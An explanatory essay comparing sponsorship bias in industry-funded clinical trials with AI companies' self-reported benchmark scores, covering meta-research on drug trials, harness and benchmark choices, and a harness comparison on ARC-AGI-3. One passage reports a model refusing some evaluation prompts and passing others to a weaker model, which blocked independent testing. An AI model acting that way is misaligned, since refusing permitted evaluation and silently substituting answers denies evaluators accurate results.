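# Sponsorship bias in industry-funded clinical trials as an analogy for self-reported AI results

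## How drug trials and AI model launches report results

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favor their funder's product. The term comes from medicine, where the sponsor of a clinical trial, which pays for it and usually controls its design and data, is often the drug's manufacturer. Researchers have compared manufacturers' trials with other trials since the mid-1990s. The philosopher Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, counts hundreds of such comparisons, and in the pooled data industry-funded trials reported favorable results about 27% more often than other trials. Research that studies other research in this way is called meta-research.

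AI companies are in a similar position to drug companies that fund their own trials. A model launch is the public release of a model with the announcement and technical report that present its scores. Many of those scores come from the company selling the model. Whether the causes of sponsorship bias in medicine also affect model launches depends on who makes which decisions, and when.

### A drug trial, from protocol to journal article

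Before a company enrolls anyone in a trial of a new migraine pill, it writes a protocol that specifies which patients may join, what dose they take and for how long, what the doctors will measure, and how the statisticians will analyze it. The protocol also names the comparator, which is what the other patients get, such as a placebo or a rival drug. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol and regulators often comment on it, but the company makes most of the choices. Sismondo lists comparators, doses, patient populations, trial durations and surrogate endpoints (laboratory measures that stand in for what patients care about) among the choices a company can use to make a good result likely. He notes that Merck used most of these techniques across its published trials of the painkiller rofecoxib.

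A computer then assigns each patient at random to the pill or the comparator. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity and everything else, so a difference at the end is evidence that the pill caused it. Blinding means that neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking what, so their hopes don't affect the measurements. The sponsor has less room to influence these steps. Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, told a workshop that blinding and randomization usually do not differ by sponsor, largely because regulation often covers them. Her talk appears in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

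The protocol also fixes a primary outcome, the one measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. For the migraine pill, it might be the number of headache days in the third month. Naming the outcome in advance prevents the sponsor from choosing whichever measure happens to look good. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. If a sponsor took twenty independent measurements of a useless pill's effects and could choose among them afterwards, the probability of having at least one significant result to report would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

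Once the last patient has finished, someone breaks the blind and analyzes the data. This involves deciding, for example, how to handle patients who dropped out and which subgroups to examine. A good protocol settles many of these choices beforehand, but rarely all of them. The people doing this work mostly answer to the sponsor. According to Sismondo, 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organizations, firms that run trials for hire. Bero and her colleagues found that in 200 industry-funded drug trials with academic lead investigators, the sponsor took part in the design of 92%, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%.

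The company reports its results in a regulatory file and a journal article. The file contains full reports of the trials and goes to an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, whose own reviewers must find it persuasive before the company may sell the drug. Doctors read the journal article, which is only a few pages long. The sponsor has wide discretion over whether and when to publish it and which results to put in the abstract. Sismondo writes that a ghostwriter often drafts the article and the named academics have limited opportunity to contribute. Because both documents describe the same trial, researchers can compare them, and much of what they know about selective reporting in medicine comes from these comparisons.

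### A model launch, from training to technical report

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is detailed enough for readers to trace how the results were reported, as they can with a drug trial. It also covers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

The developer first decides what text and other data the model learns from, saves snapshots of the model during training, and picks one to sell. Anthropic reports scores for the final snapshots. A drug company cannot see its trial's results before patients enroll, but a developer can score each snapshot on the tests whose results it will later publish, and train further where the scores are low. Test questions can also end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. For one set of mathematics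 problems taken from June 2026 papers, Anthropic says it has not checked for contamination and cannot rule it out.

AI developers choose which benchmarks to report. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and far more exist than fit in a table. The summary table for Fable 5.1 has thirteen. Developers sometimes alter benchmarks too. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics benchmark because of typos, ambiguities or missing information. It also dropped 34 of 200 tasks from ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, because even the original program did poorly on the hidden tests. Anthropic discloses both changes, and the reasons are sensible, but the resulting scores cannot be compared directly with scores on the unaltered versions.

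The harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks itself, found that changing the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, on a popular coding benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The 37.3% listed beside it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a public leaderboard and was obtained in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. Testing each model in its maker's product is defensible because many customers use it that way, and Anthropic says version 4.0 is less sensitive to the harness than earlier versions. The 18.5-point gap still reflects differences in both the models and the harnesses.

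Results also depend on how the developer runs the test. Anthropic's standard practice is to run the model at maximum effort, which lets it reason at greatest length, and to average five trials. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the mean. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, the text of the card gives the score at medium effort, 63.6%, because Fable 5.1 does worse there at higher effort, adding small unrequested edits that the grader fails. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but reported scores without it. Even at its best setting, Fable 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor's 64.9%.

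The developer puts rivals' scores next to its own. In the summary table, the only model from another company is GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no score on five of the thirteen benchmarks. Anthropic took these scores from the rival's own publications or from leaderboards. This is common practice. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a method note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, also uses other companies' self-reported scores by default, meaning scores that a model's own developer measured and published. A single row can therefore combine results that two companies measured under two sets of test conditions. The tables also include some losses for the developer's own model. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Fable 5.1 by 92.5% to 90.0% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra leads by 65.5% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE 2, a test of very long programming tasks.

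A model's launch announcement is shorter and more positive than its technical report. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", showed a comparison table, quoted a selection of customers with early access and linked to the system card for the rest. News coverage tends to start from such material, sometimes with a warning. TechSpot, for example, reported the Fable 5.1 scores but cautioned that they were Anthropic's own.

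Outside organizations do some of the testing. METR (2026), which evaluates what advanced models can do, examined Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result. Drug sponsors sometimes write a similar right to see the manuscript into their contracts with researchers. METR discloses the arrangement at the top of its page, but readers don't know what changed between the draft and the final text. Model launches also generally have no equivalent of the regulatory file, a fuller account that outsiders could use to check the public one.

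### Three causes of sponsorship bias

Bero defines bias as a systematic deviation from the truth in a study's results. Three practices account for much of the bias in company-funded trials, and each could have a counterpart in an AI model launch. The examples below are invented.

Comparator choice means testing a product against something it will probably beat. For example, a company might test its new sleeping pill against an older drug at half the usual dose, then report that the new pill outperformed standard treatment. Similarly, an AI developer launching a model might run it at maximum effort and a rival's model at the default setting, then report a six-point lead that would vanish if both ran at maximum.

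In selective publication, a sponsor publishes favorable studies or scores and withholds the others. For example, a company might run four trials of a heartburn drug and publish only the two that show a benefit. Similarly, an AI developer might test its model on thirty benchmarks and report only the twelve on which it beats its rivals.

Outcome switching means replacing, adding or dropping outcomes after the plan was fixed, without disclosing the change. For example, a trial protocol might name pain after twelve weeks as the primary outcome. If the drug fails on that measure, the researchers might present pain after four weeks, where the drug did better, as the main result. Similarly, an AI developer might plan to judge its coding model by the share of tasks it solves on the first attempt. If that score is disappointing, the developer might instead publish the share solved within five attempts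 under the same benchmark's name.

Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published and four others were published with only selected outcomes, according to Bero. Outcome switching is harder to identify in AI because developers seldom publish a plan in advance, whereas drug companies have to file one in a public register before patients enroll.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and each leads on ten of twenty benchmarks. If the first developer publishes only eight of its ten wins, every score in its table is accurate and reproducible, but readers will think its model is plainly better. The medical evidence is similar. In the pooled comparison that Sismondo describes, industry trials did no worse than others on standard quality checks, such as how they concealed the assignment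 of patients or followed them up, and their blinding was better. Those checks did not cover the source of the bias. Companies have sometimes gone further, and Sismondo cites a trial of the antidepressant citalopram whose published conclusions the data could not support, but fraud is a separate problem with separate remedies.

### When an AI case counts as a parallel

A similarity between an AI model launch and a drug trial is informative only if the same mechanism is at work in both and there is evidence that it actually happens. Opportunities to mislead are common, so the existence of one is weak evidence that anyone has misled. It also matters whether outsiders could detect the bias, because readers can discount a bias they can see, but a hidden one requires disclosure rules or independent testing.

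The Terminal-Bench row is a weak example of bias. It resembles comparator choice because the rival's score comes from different software, but whether the difference favored Fable 5.1 is unknown. Anthropic disclosed the difference well. An outsider can spot it by reading the card and could measure its effect by running both models in one harness.

A drug company must show that its drug works before selling it, but no law generally requires the same of an AI developer. Anthropic's system card names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the company meets both with a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks. How well the model writes software is left to the company and its customers, apart from the ordinary law on deceptive advertising.

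The other difference helps readers, because repeating a large drug trial takes years and millions of dollars, while outsiders can often rerun a benchmark within days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9. By November 10, a public leaderboard had an independent score for Fable 5.2 on 55 tasks of building 3D scenes, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). Broader checks cost more. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports running the model through nine evaluations. The model produced 275 million tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers bill for text), which would cost about $11,000 at list price, not counting the input.

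Rerunning a test also requires access to the model. In June 2026, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model refused some test prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and on ProgramBench the substitution rate reached 100%. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available only to partners Anthropic had approved.

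## Psychiatric drugs tested by rival manufacturers

The 27% figure that Sismondo cites comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other sponsors, and pooled the findings where the papers reported comparable numbers.

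The risk ratio is the share of favorable studies among company-funded studies divided by the share among independently funded ones. For efficacy results, the ratio was 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favor the product, then about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies do. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.17 to 1.37, or about 59 to 69 studies in this example. For favorable conclusions, which are the researchers' overall verdicts, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also agreed with the underlying results less often in company-funded studies, with a ratio of 0.83.

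The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They found no difference between drugs and devices in how sponsorship related to conclusions, but only four papers allowed that comparison. Standard quality checks do not explain the gap, because company-funded studies did as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding.

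The review's search ended in February 2015, but the guide to trial protocols *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still gives the review's 1.34 as the figure for conclusions. Newer studies of individual trials are mostly consistent with that figure but narrow down where the gap lies. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) pooled 509 trials from three leading journals using odds ratios. The odds of a good outcome are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. New treatments multiplied patients' odds of a good outcome by 1.92 in company-funded trials and by 1.32 in nonprofit-funded trials.

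Most of that difference came from drug trials with surrogate endpoints, where the two figures were 4.10 and 1.66. In drug trials that measured outcomes such as death or stroke, they were 1.55 and 1.29, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Without the drug trials, the gap nearly vanished (1.44 and 1.38). In cardiovascular medicine, a 2023 analysis, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between company funding and the size of treatment effects. However, companies had funded 88% of those trials, which left few others for comparison.

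None of this proves that a sponsor's money changes results, because companies may simply fund trials of drugs that are more likely to work. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022) studied trials of biologics, which are drugs made from living organisms. They found a statistically significant benefit in 85% of the company-funded trials and 67% of the others. They argue that a higher success rate is to be expected, because a company spends millions on development and funds trials only of its most promising candidates.

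Good scores at AI launches have a similar innocent explanation. Developers tend to release a model when it is better than their last one, so its scores would usually look good even if they measured them impartially. To separate a product's quality from its seller's influence on the results, researchers need cases where different companies tested the same products.

### Antipsychotics that beat each other

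In the 1990s several companies introduced second-generation antipsychotics for schizophrenia, then ran head-to-head trials, which compare one active drug with another. The new drugs largely replaced older ones. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of these trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). No ranking of the three drugs could make all the claims in that title true.

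Researchers took the 30 company-funded reports that had an abstract, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favored, on a six-point scale. The sponsor's drug was favored in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), and the physicians agreed on the favored drug every time. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts favored the sponsor's drug.

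Eli Lilly sells olanzapine and Janssen sells risperidone, and each company's trials comparing the two tended to favor its own drug. Heres and colleagues tabulated 21 reports on five pairs of rival drugs, and 18 favored the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone in the same kind of patient, so companies' habit of testing promising drugs cannot explain these results.

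On this scale, however, an abstract counted as favoring the sponsor's drug even if it described the two drugs as about equal and gave the sponsor's a minor advantage. Some of the 27 wins may therefore reflect the wording of the abstracts more than the trial data.

Missing trials could also produce this pattern. If the drugs were equally good, each sponsor would win half its trials. Companies that withheld only losses would then have had to withhold about 24 trials, nearly as many as they published, to end up with 27 published wins and three published losses. Heres and colleagues looked instead at how the companies had designed and reported the trials, and found several practices that could put a rival's drug at a disadvantage.

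The choice of dose could favor the sponsor's drug. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without more benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its trials, while rival manufacturers consistently used higher doses and in some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials set a drug's dose too low. Several capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose, and some gave clozapine at average doses below 400 mg, although patients with treatment-resistant illness had responded to 600 or even 900 mg.

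How quickly doctors raise the dose also matters. They have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but can start patients on olanzapine without doing so. In a trial of a few weeks, a drug that needs a slow start has less time to work at full strength. Raising its dose faster makes side effects more likely.

Entry criteria could bias a trial against an older drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials first compared newer drugs with it, so some volunteers may already have tried it without success. Few reports stated whether the researchers had excluded such patients. Including them would make risperidone look worse than it is for patients who have not taken it before.

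Researchers also had choices in the statistical analysis. In two trials, they would have called a drug equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. One research group corrected for multiple tests in one study but not in a comparable one. Some trials kept only the patients who had responded in the first weeks, then reported further improvement among them.

Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. The two people who looked for these flaws knew who had sponsored each trial, and nobody reran a trial with a fairer dose to see whether the winner changed. Later evidence is mixed. In *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (2008), a review of randomized trials, the main differences favored the funder's drug in five of six company-funded studies. But a 2024 meta-analysis, *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing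 antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, showed no average advantage for sponsored drugs in how many patients stopped treatment for any reason. That outcome is harder to skew than a symptom score, but it is only one of several that matter.

### Choosing the opponent and the kind of test

Head-to-head trials in other fields also tend to favor their sponsors. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, drew a random half of the trial reports published in 2011 and found 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 patients each. Companies funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of the patients. The odds of a result favorable to the experimental treatment were 2.8 times as high with company funding (1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if 60% of independently funded trials were favorable, about 81% of company-funded trials would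 be.

The type of trial mattered about as much as the funding. A superiority trial tests whether a new drug is better than an old one. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the new drug is not worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. If the old drug helps 60% of patients and the margin is 10 points, a new drug that helps 57% succeeds as long as the data rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points. Showing non-inferiority can be a sensible goal for a drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects, but a wide margin makes success easy.

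Flacco and colleagues found favorable results in 68% of superiority trials and 88% of non-inferiority or equivalence trials. Of the 57 non-inferiority or equivalence trials that companies funded, 55 had favorable results. Companies also used these designs more often than other funders did. Bias may not explain all of the high success rate, since a new drug that resembles an old one will usually work about as well.

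A company can also avoid testing its drug against a competitor's. Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, examined 577 trials involving 15 large companies. In 67% of them, a single company owned everything being tested. Among trials with an active comparator, excluding those that only compared doses or ways of giving one drug, the share was 47%. In the biologics trials that Gazendam and colleagues studied, 79 of 116 company-funded trials (68%) used a placebo or no comparator, compared with 17 of 35 others (49%). The 78% in the article's abstract appears to be a mistake. A placebo trial can show that a drug works, but it gives a doctor little help in choosing between two drugs.

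Rival companies almost never fund a trial together, which would require them to agree on doses, patients and outcomes. Only three of the 182 company-funded trials in Flacco and colleagues' sample had funding from the makers of both competing drugs.

### The same two drugs under different funders

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, held the choice of comparison drug constant by using the fact that different funders have often tested the same two psychiatric drugs against each other. Her main sample has 509 published randomized, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive a particular treatment). She counts an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, supplied the data, employed an author or appeared in the authors'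 conflict-of-interest statements.

Her opening example compares Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993, with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in one of the three trials with other funding. This is weak evidence because there were so few trials. If funding made no difference, randomly shuffling the 17 results would give the three other trials at most one Effexor win about 12% of the time.

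Her comparison of paroxetine with a placebo shows how she measures the effect of sponsorship. In the trials with the manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the trials without it, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to the placebo, a lead of 2 points. The estimated effect is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

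The paroxetine figure is fragile because Oostrom had 29 sponsored paroxetine arms but only one unsponsored arm, according to the appendix. Across all five drugs she could compare with a placebo in this way, the average lead was about 17 points with a sponsor and 8 without, though amitriptyline's lead was larger without a sponsor. When two active drugs were compared directly, the sponsorship effect was positive in 18 of 25 antidepressant pairs and 9 of 12 antipsychotic pairs.

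A regression combines these comparisons:

y<sub>ij</sub> = α + β·Sponsor<sub>ij</sub> + γ·X<sub>ij</sub> + G<sub>d(i),p(j)</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here y is how well arm i did in trial j, usually relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective arm. Sponsor is 1 for a sponsored arm and 0 otherwise. X stands for the publication year and the symptom scale, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained variation. G is a separate baseline for each drug in each pair, so paroxetine against a placebo has one baseline and paroxetine against Prozac has another. Because of these baselines, β measures only how a drug's results change with its sponsorship when it is compared with the same treatment, and excludes any advantage from having a better drug or choosing a weaker comparison.

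Antidepressant trials count the patients whose depression score fell by at least half, while antipsychotic trials report the average change in a symptom score. Oostrom put both on a common scale measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely results vary. The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. This is about half of the average arm's lead over its placebo or weakest opponent, which was 0.35. The ratio compares average effects, so it does not mean that half of the recoveries on sponsored drugs were only apparent. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, compared with an average of 24%.

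| Trials in Oostrom's comparison | Effect of sponsorship (SD) | Average lead (SD) | Effect as a share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Drug against placebo | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| Drug against drug | 0.12 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Antidepressants | 0.22 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.31 | 30% |
| Pairs with some independent trials | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
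| Pairs with only company-funded trials | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The result is weakest for antipsychotics, the drugs whose contradictory trials Heres and colleagues made famous. The sample has only 315 antipsychotic arms, and the estimate is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the one for antidepressants, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding.

The effect is largest where only companies funded the trials. Oostrom's explanation is that rival manufacturers each have a reason to favor their own drug, while an independent funder has no reason to favor either. AI launches are more like the trials funded by rival manufacturers, because each developer publishes a table comparing its own model with the other's. Researchers could also apply her method to AI by taking the same two models and comparing the performance gap each developer reports with the gap an outsider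 measures.

Timing is an alternative explanation for her result. A drug whose early trials overstate its efficacy by chance is more likely to win approval, and its later results will then tend to fall back toward its true efficacy. Since manufacturers run more of the early trials, their results would look better even without bias. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the effect fell to 0.14, and with only post-approval trials it was 0.15. It was 0.10 when she gave larger trials more weight, and also when she dropped the trials from before 1991. The effect remains in each of these analyses, but 0.17 is toward the high end of her estimates.

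Oostrom also checked whether companies choose weaker comparators. She rated each comparator by its average performance in its other trials, so that the result of the trial in question could not affect the rating. For the same drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations weaker. This is direct evidence that companies choose weaker comparators. The 0.17 figure does not include this effect, because it compares only trials with the same comparator.

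Weaker comparison treatments may not have added much to the reported leads. When Oostrom compared each drug only with itself across trials, without requiring the same comparison treatment, the estimate barely moved, from 0.17 to 0.18. This is only a rough check because the two versions define the lead slightly differently. She also found that companies tend to fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do, which explains part of the gap but not what remains when the drugs are the same.

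### Trial design or missing trials

Sponsors could produce the 0.17 by designing and running trials that favor their drugs, or by running ordinary trials and publishing the ones that went well. Oostrom tried to measure both.

Studies of St. John's wort, an herbal remedy, show how a trial's design can affect its result. An independent meta-analysis in 1996 concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial that found no effect in major depression. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed and that even the herb's advocates did not claim it helped such people.

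To look for this kind of choice across her sample, Oostrom recorded each trial's size, length and dose, and its patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. She estimated how each characteristic related to a drug's results, then used those estimates to predict each arm's results. If sponsors chose conditions that suited their drugs, the predictions should have been better for sponsored arms. The predicted advantage was only 0.006 standard deviations, or about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

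The 95% interval around that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so observed design could still explain nearly half of the effect. Her data also lack most of the design choices that Heres and colleagues blamed, including how fast doctors raised the dose, whether patients had already failed on the rival drug, and how wide a non-inferiority margin was. The data record only the initial or minimum dose, which would not reveal a risperidone trial that let patients go up to 12 mg. The low figure for observed design therefore doesn't rule out trial design as a whole as a cause of the effect.

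There is stronger evidence that companies' good results were more likely to be published than their bad ones. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, which earlier reviewers had obtained from regulators, registries and companies. For sponsored arms, each additional standard deviation of relative efficacy was associated with an increase of 15 percentage points in the chance of publication. For unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

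How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on the trials that nobody outside has seen. Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in her data. She concluded that for each trial she could observe, there were about four in total. She then added copies of the 77 unpublished trials to stand in for the missing ones:

- With each unpublished trial added once, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%.
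- With each added four times, on the assumption that every known unpublished trial represents four, it fell by about 50%.
- With enough copies to make the whole sample four times as large, which took 19 of each, it fell by about 90%.

The claim that unpublished trials explain 50 to 90% of the effect comes from the last two figures. Both depend on the unseen trials resembling the 77, in which sponsored drugs did worse than the same drugs without a sponsor, so each added copy lowers the estimate. If companies also left many unremarkable trials unpublished, for lack of time or interest, the true share would be smaller. Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and reports large standard errors. Erick Turner's comparisons of regulatory files with journal articles need less guesswork, because the files contain the unpublished trials.

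If selective publication is the main cause, registration should help, because a public record of every trial shows which ones went unpublished. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005. Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones, a statistically significant drop. Among trials that were themselves registered, the effect was close to zero, but the difference from unregistered trials was significant only at the 10% level.

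Registration coincided with other changes. A 2007 US law required companies to report results for many trials, and journals and researchers were coming to expect more openness. The sponsorship effect declined gradually and kept falling after that law, so Oostrom cannot say how much of the drop came from registration. Only 12% of the arms in her sample came from registered trials. Her figure of 23% also shows that a registered trial can still go unpublished.

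### Whether funding should count as a bias

Cochrane's reviewers, who pool the results of trials, grade each trial using the risk-of-bias tool, a checklist with items such as randomization and blinding. In 2013 Bero proposed adding the source of funding to the checklist, and the epidemiologist Jonathan Sterne opposed the proposal.

Bero argued that funding meets the definition of a bias, because it shifts results systematically in one direction, and that researchers have measured the shift. Her opponents assume that reviewers can identify every way a sponsor influences a trial, measure it accurately and correct for it in the pooled result. The 2017 Cochrane review, which she co-authored, supports her on this point, because company-funded trials passed the existing checks and still came out more favorable.

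Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that company trials tend to be run by skilled professionals following detailed procedures, and that there is little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. In his view, the main problems are unpublished trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of comparator, and marking down a sound trial because its sponsor hid a different one misidentifies the source of the bias. His example is the flu drug Tamiflu. He would not rate its published trials as biased, but he argued that the meta-analysis was biased because it almost certainly left out the negative studies.

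Sterne also used the example of Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). A trial published in 2000 compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach complications but five times as many heart attacks (confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The article attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after another trial showed an increased cardiovascular risk. In Sterne's view, the published data already contained the warning, and readers needed to examine the comparator and the interpretation. Labelling the trial as at high risk of bias would have given them a reason to dismiss that evidence.

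Sterne wanted reviewers to take funding into account. He proposed that every Cochrane review display conflicts of interest, and that reviewers search harder for unpublished results when most of the evidence comes from the product's seller. He also favored network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many drugs to estimate how they all compare, so that the results depend less on which comparison drugs any one company chose. He conceded that the tool's existing item on selective reporting worked badly, because reviewers often marked it "unclear" and disagreed with one another. That weakens one of Cochrane's findings, since an unreliable check could easily miss a difference between company-funded and other trials.

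Oostrom's estimates support Sterne's view that much of the bias comes from missing trials. But his remedy works only if reviewers can find those trials, and Oostrom could find results for fewer than a quarter of the registered trials she looked up. Without the missing results, a reviewer who treats company-funded trials like any others will overestimate how well the drug works, and the funder's name is one of the few warnings available. Readers of an AI launch table usually have the same problem, because they can't tell which scores the developer left out.

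Reporting rules for trials rely on disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing up randomized trials, asks researchers to name every funder and describe its role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model statements, from a trial funded by Merck Sharp and Dohme, discloses that the company had a role in designing the study, in collecting, analyzing and interpreting the data, and in writing the report.

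## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that earlier AI models had found very hard. OpenAI listed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8% in the same row of its launch table. Both scores are accurate and match results from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the benchmark, but they come from different test setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the setup that produced Sol's score.

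### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The foundation describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it must experiment to find out. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine rules from earlier ones. People could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

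The score depends on how many actions a model takes, and reasoning between actions doesn't count. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and a model takes a larger number, *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit for that level. With a baseline of 20 actions, a model that takes 30 earns 44% of the credit, and one that takes 40 earns 25%, the example given in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), and the final score is the average over all games.

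A typical person would score well below 100%, because many players need more actions than the median or never finish. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and bases its official scores on those. It reserves a third set of 55 for a competition.

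The squared penalty makes memory valuable. A model that forgets what a key does has to use extra actions to test it again. If it uses 60% more actions than the baseline as a result, it keeps only 39% of the credit.

### What each harness lets a model keep

Models such as Sol and Astra write out private reasoning before they act. In a game of several hundred moves, a model uses this reasoning to work out, for example, that a red block opens a door.

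ARC Prize's standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. When OpenAI examined Sol's runs in July 2026, it found that the harness discarded all private reasoning after each action, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

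The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer built for managing long conversations. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the model's software summarizes it instead of deleting the beginning. OpenAI calls this compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort, and that run cost $26,098. Its best score with the adapter was 99.9%, at high effort, and that run cost $18,817. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

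In the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort level. With the adapter, scores at all six effort levels were between 96.7% and 99.9%. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

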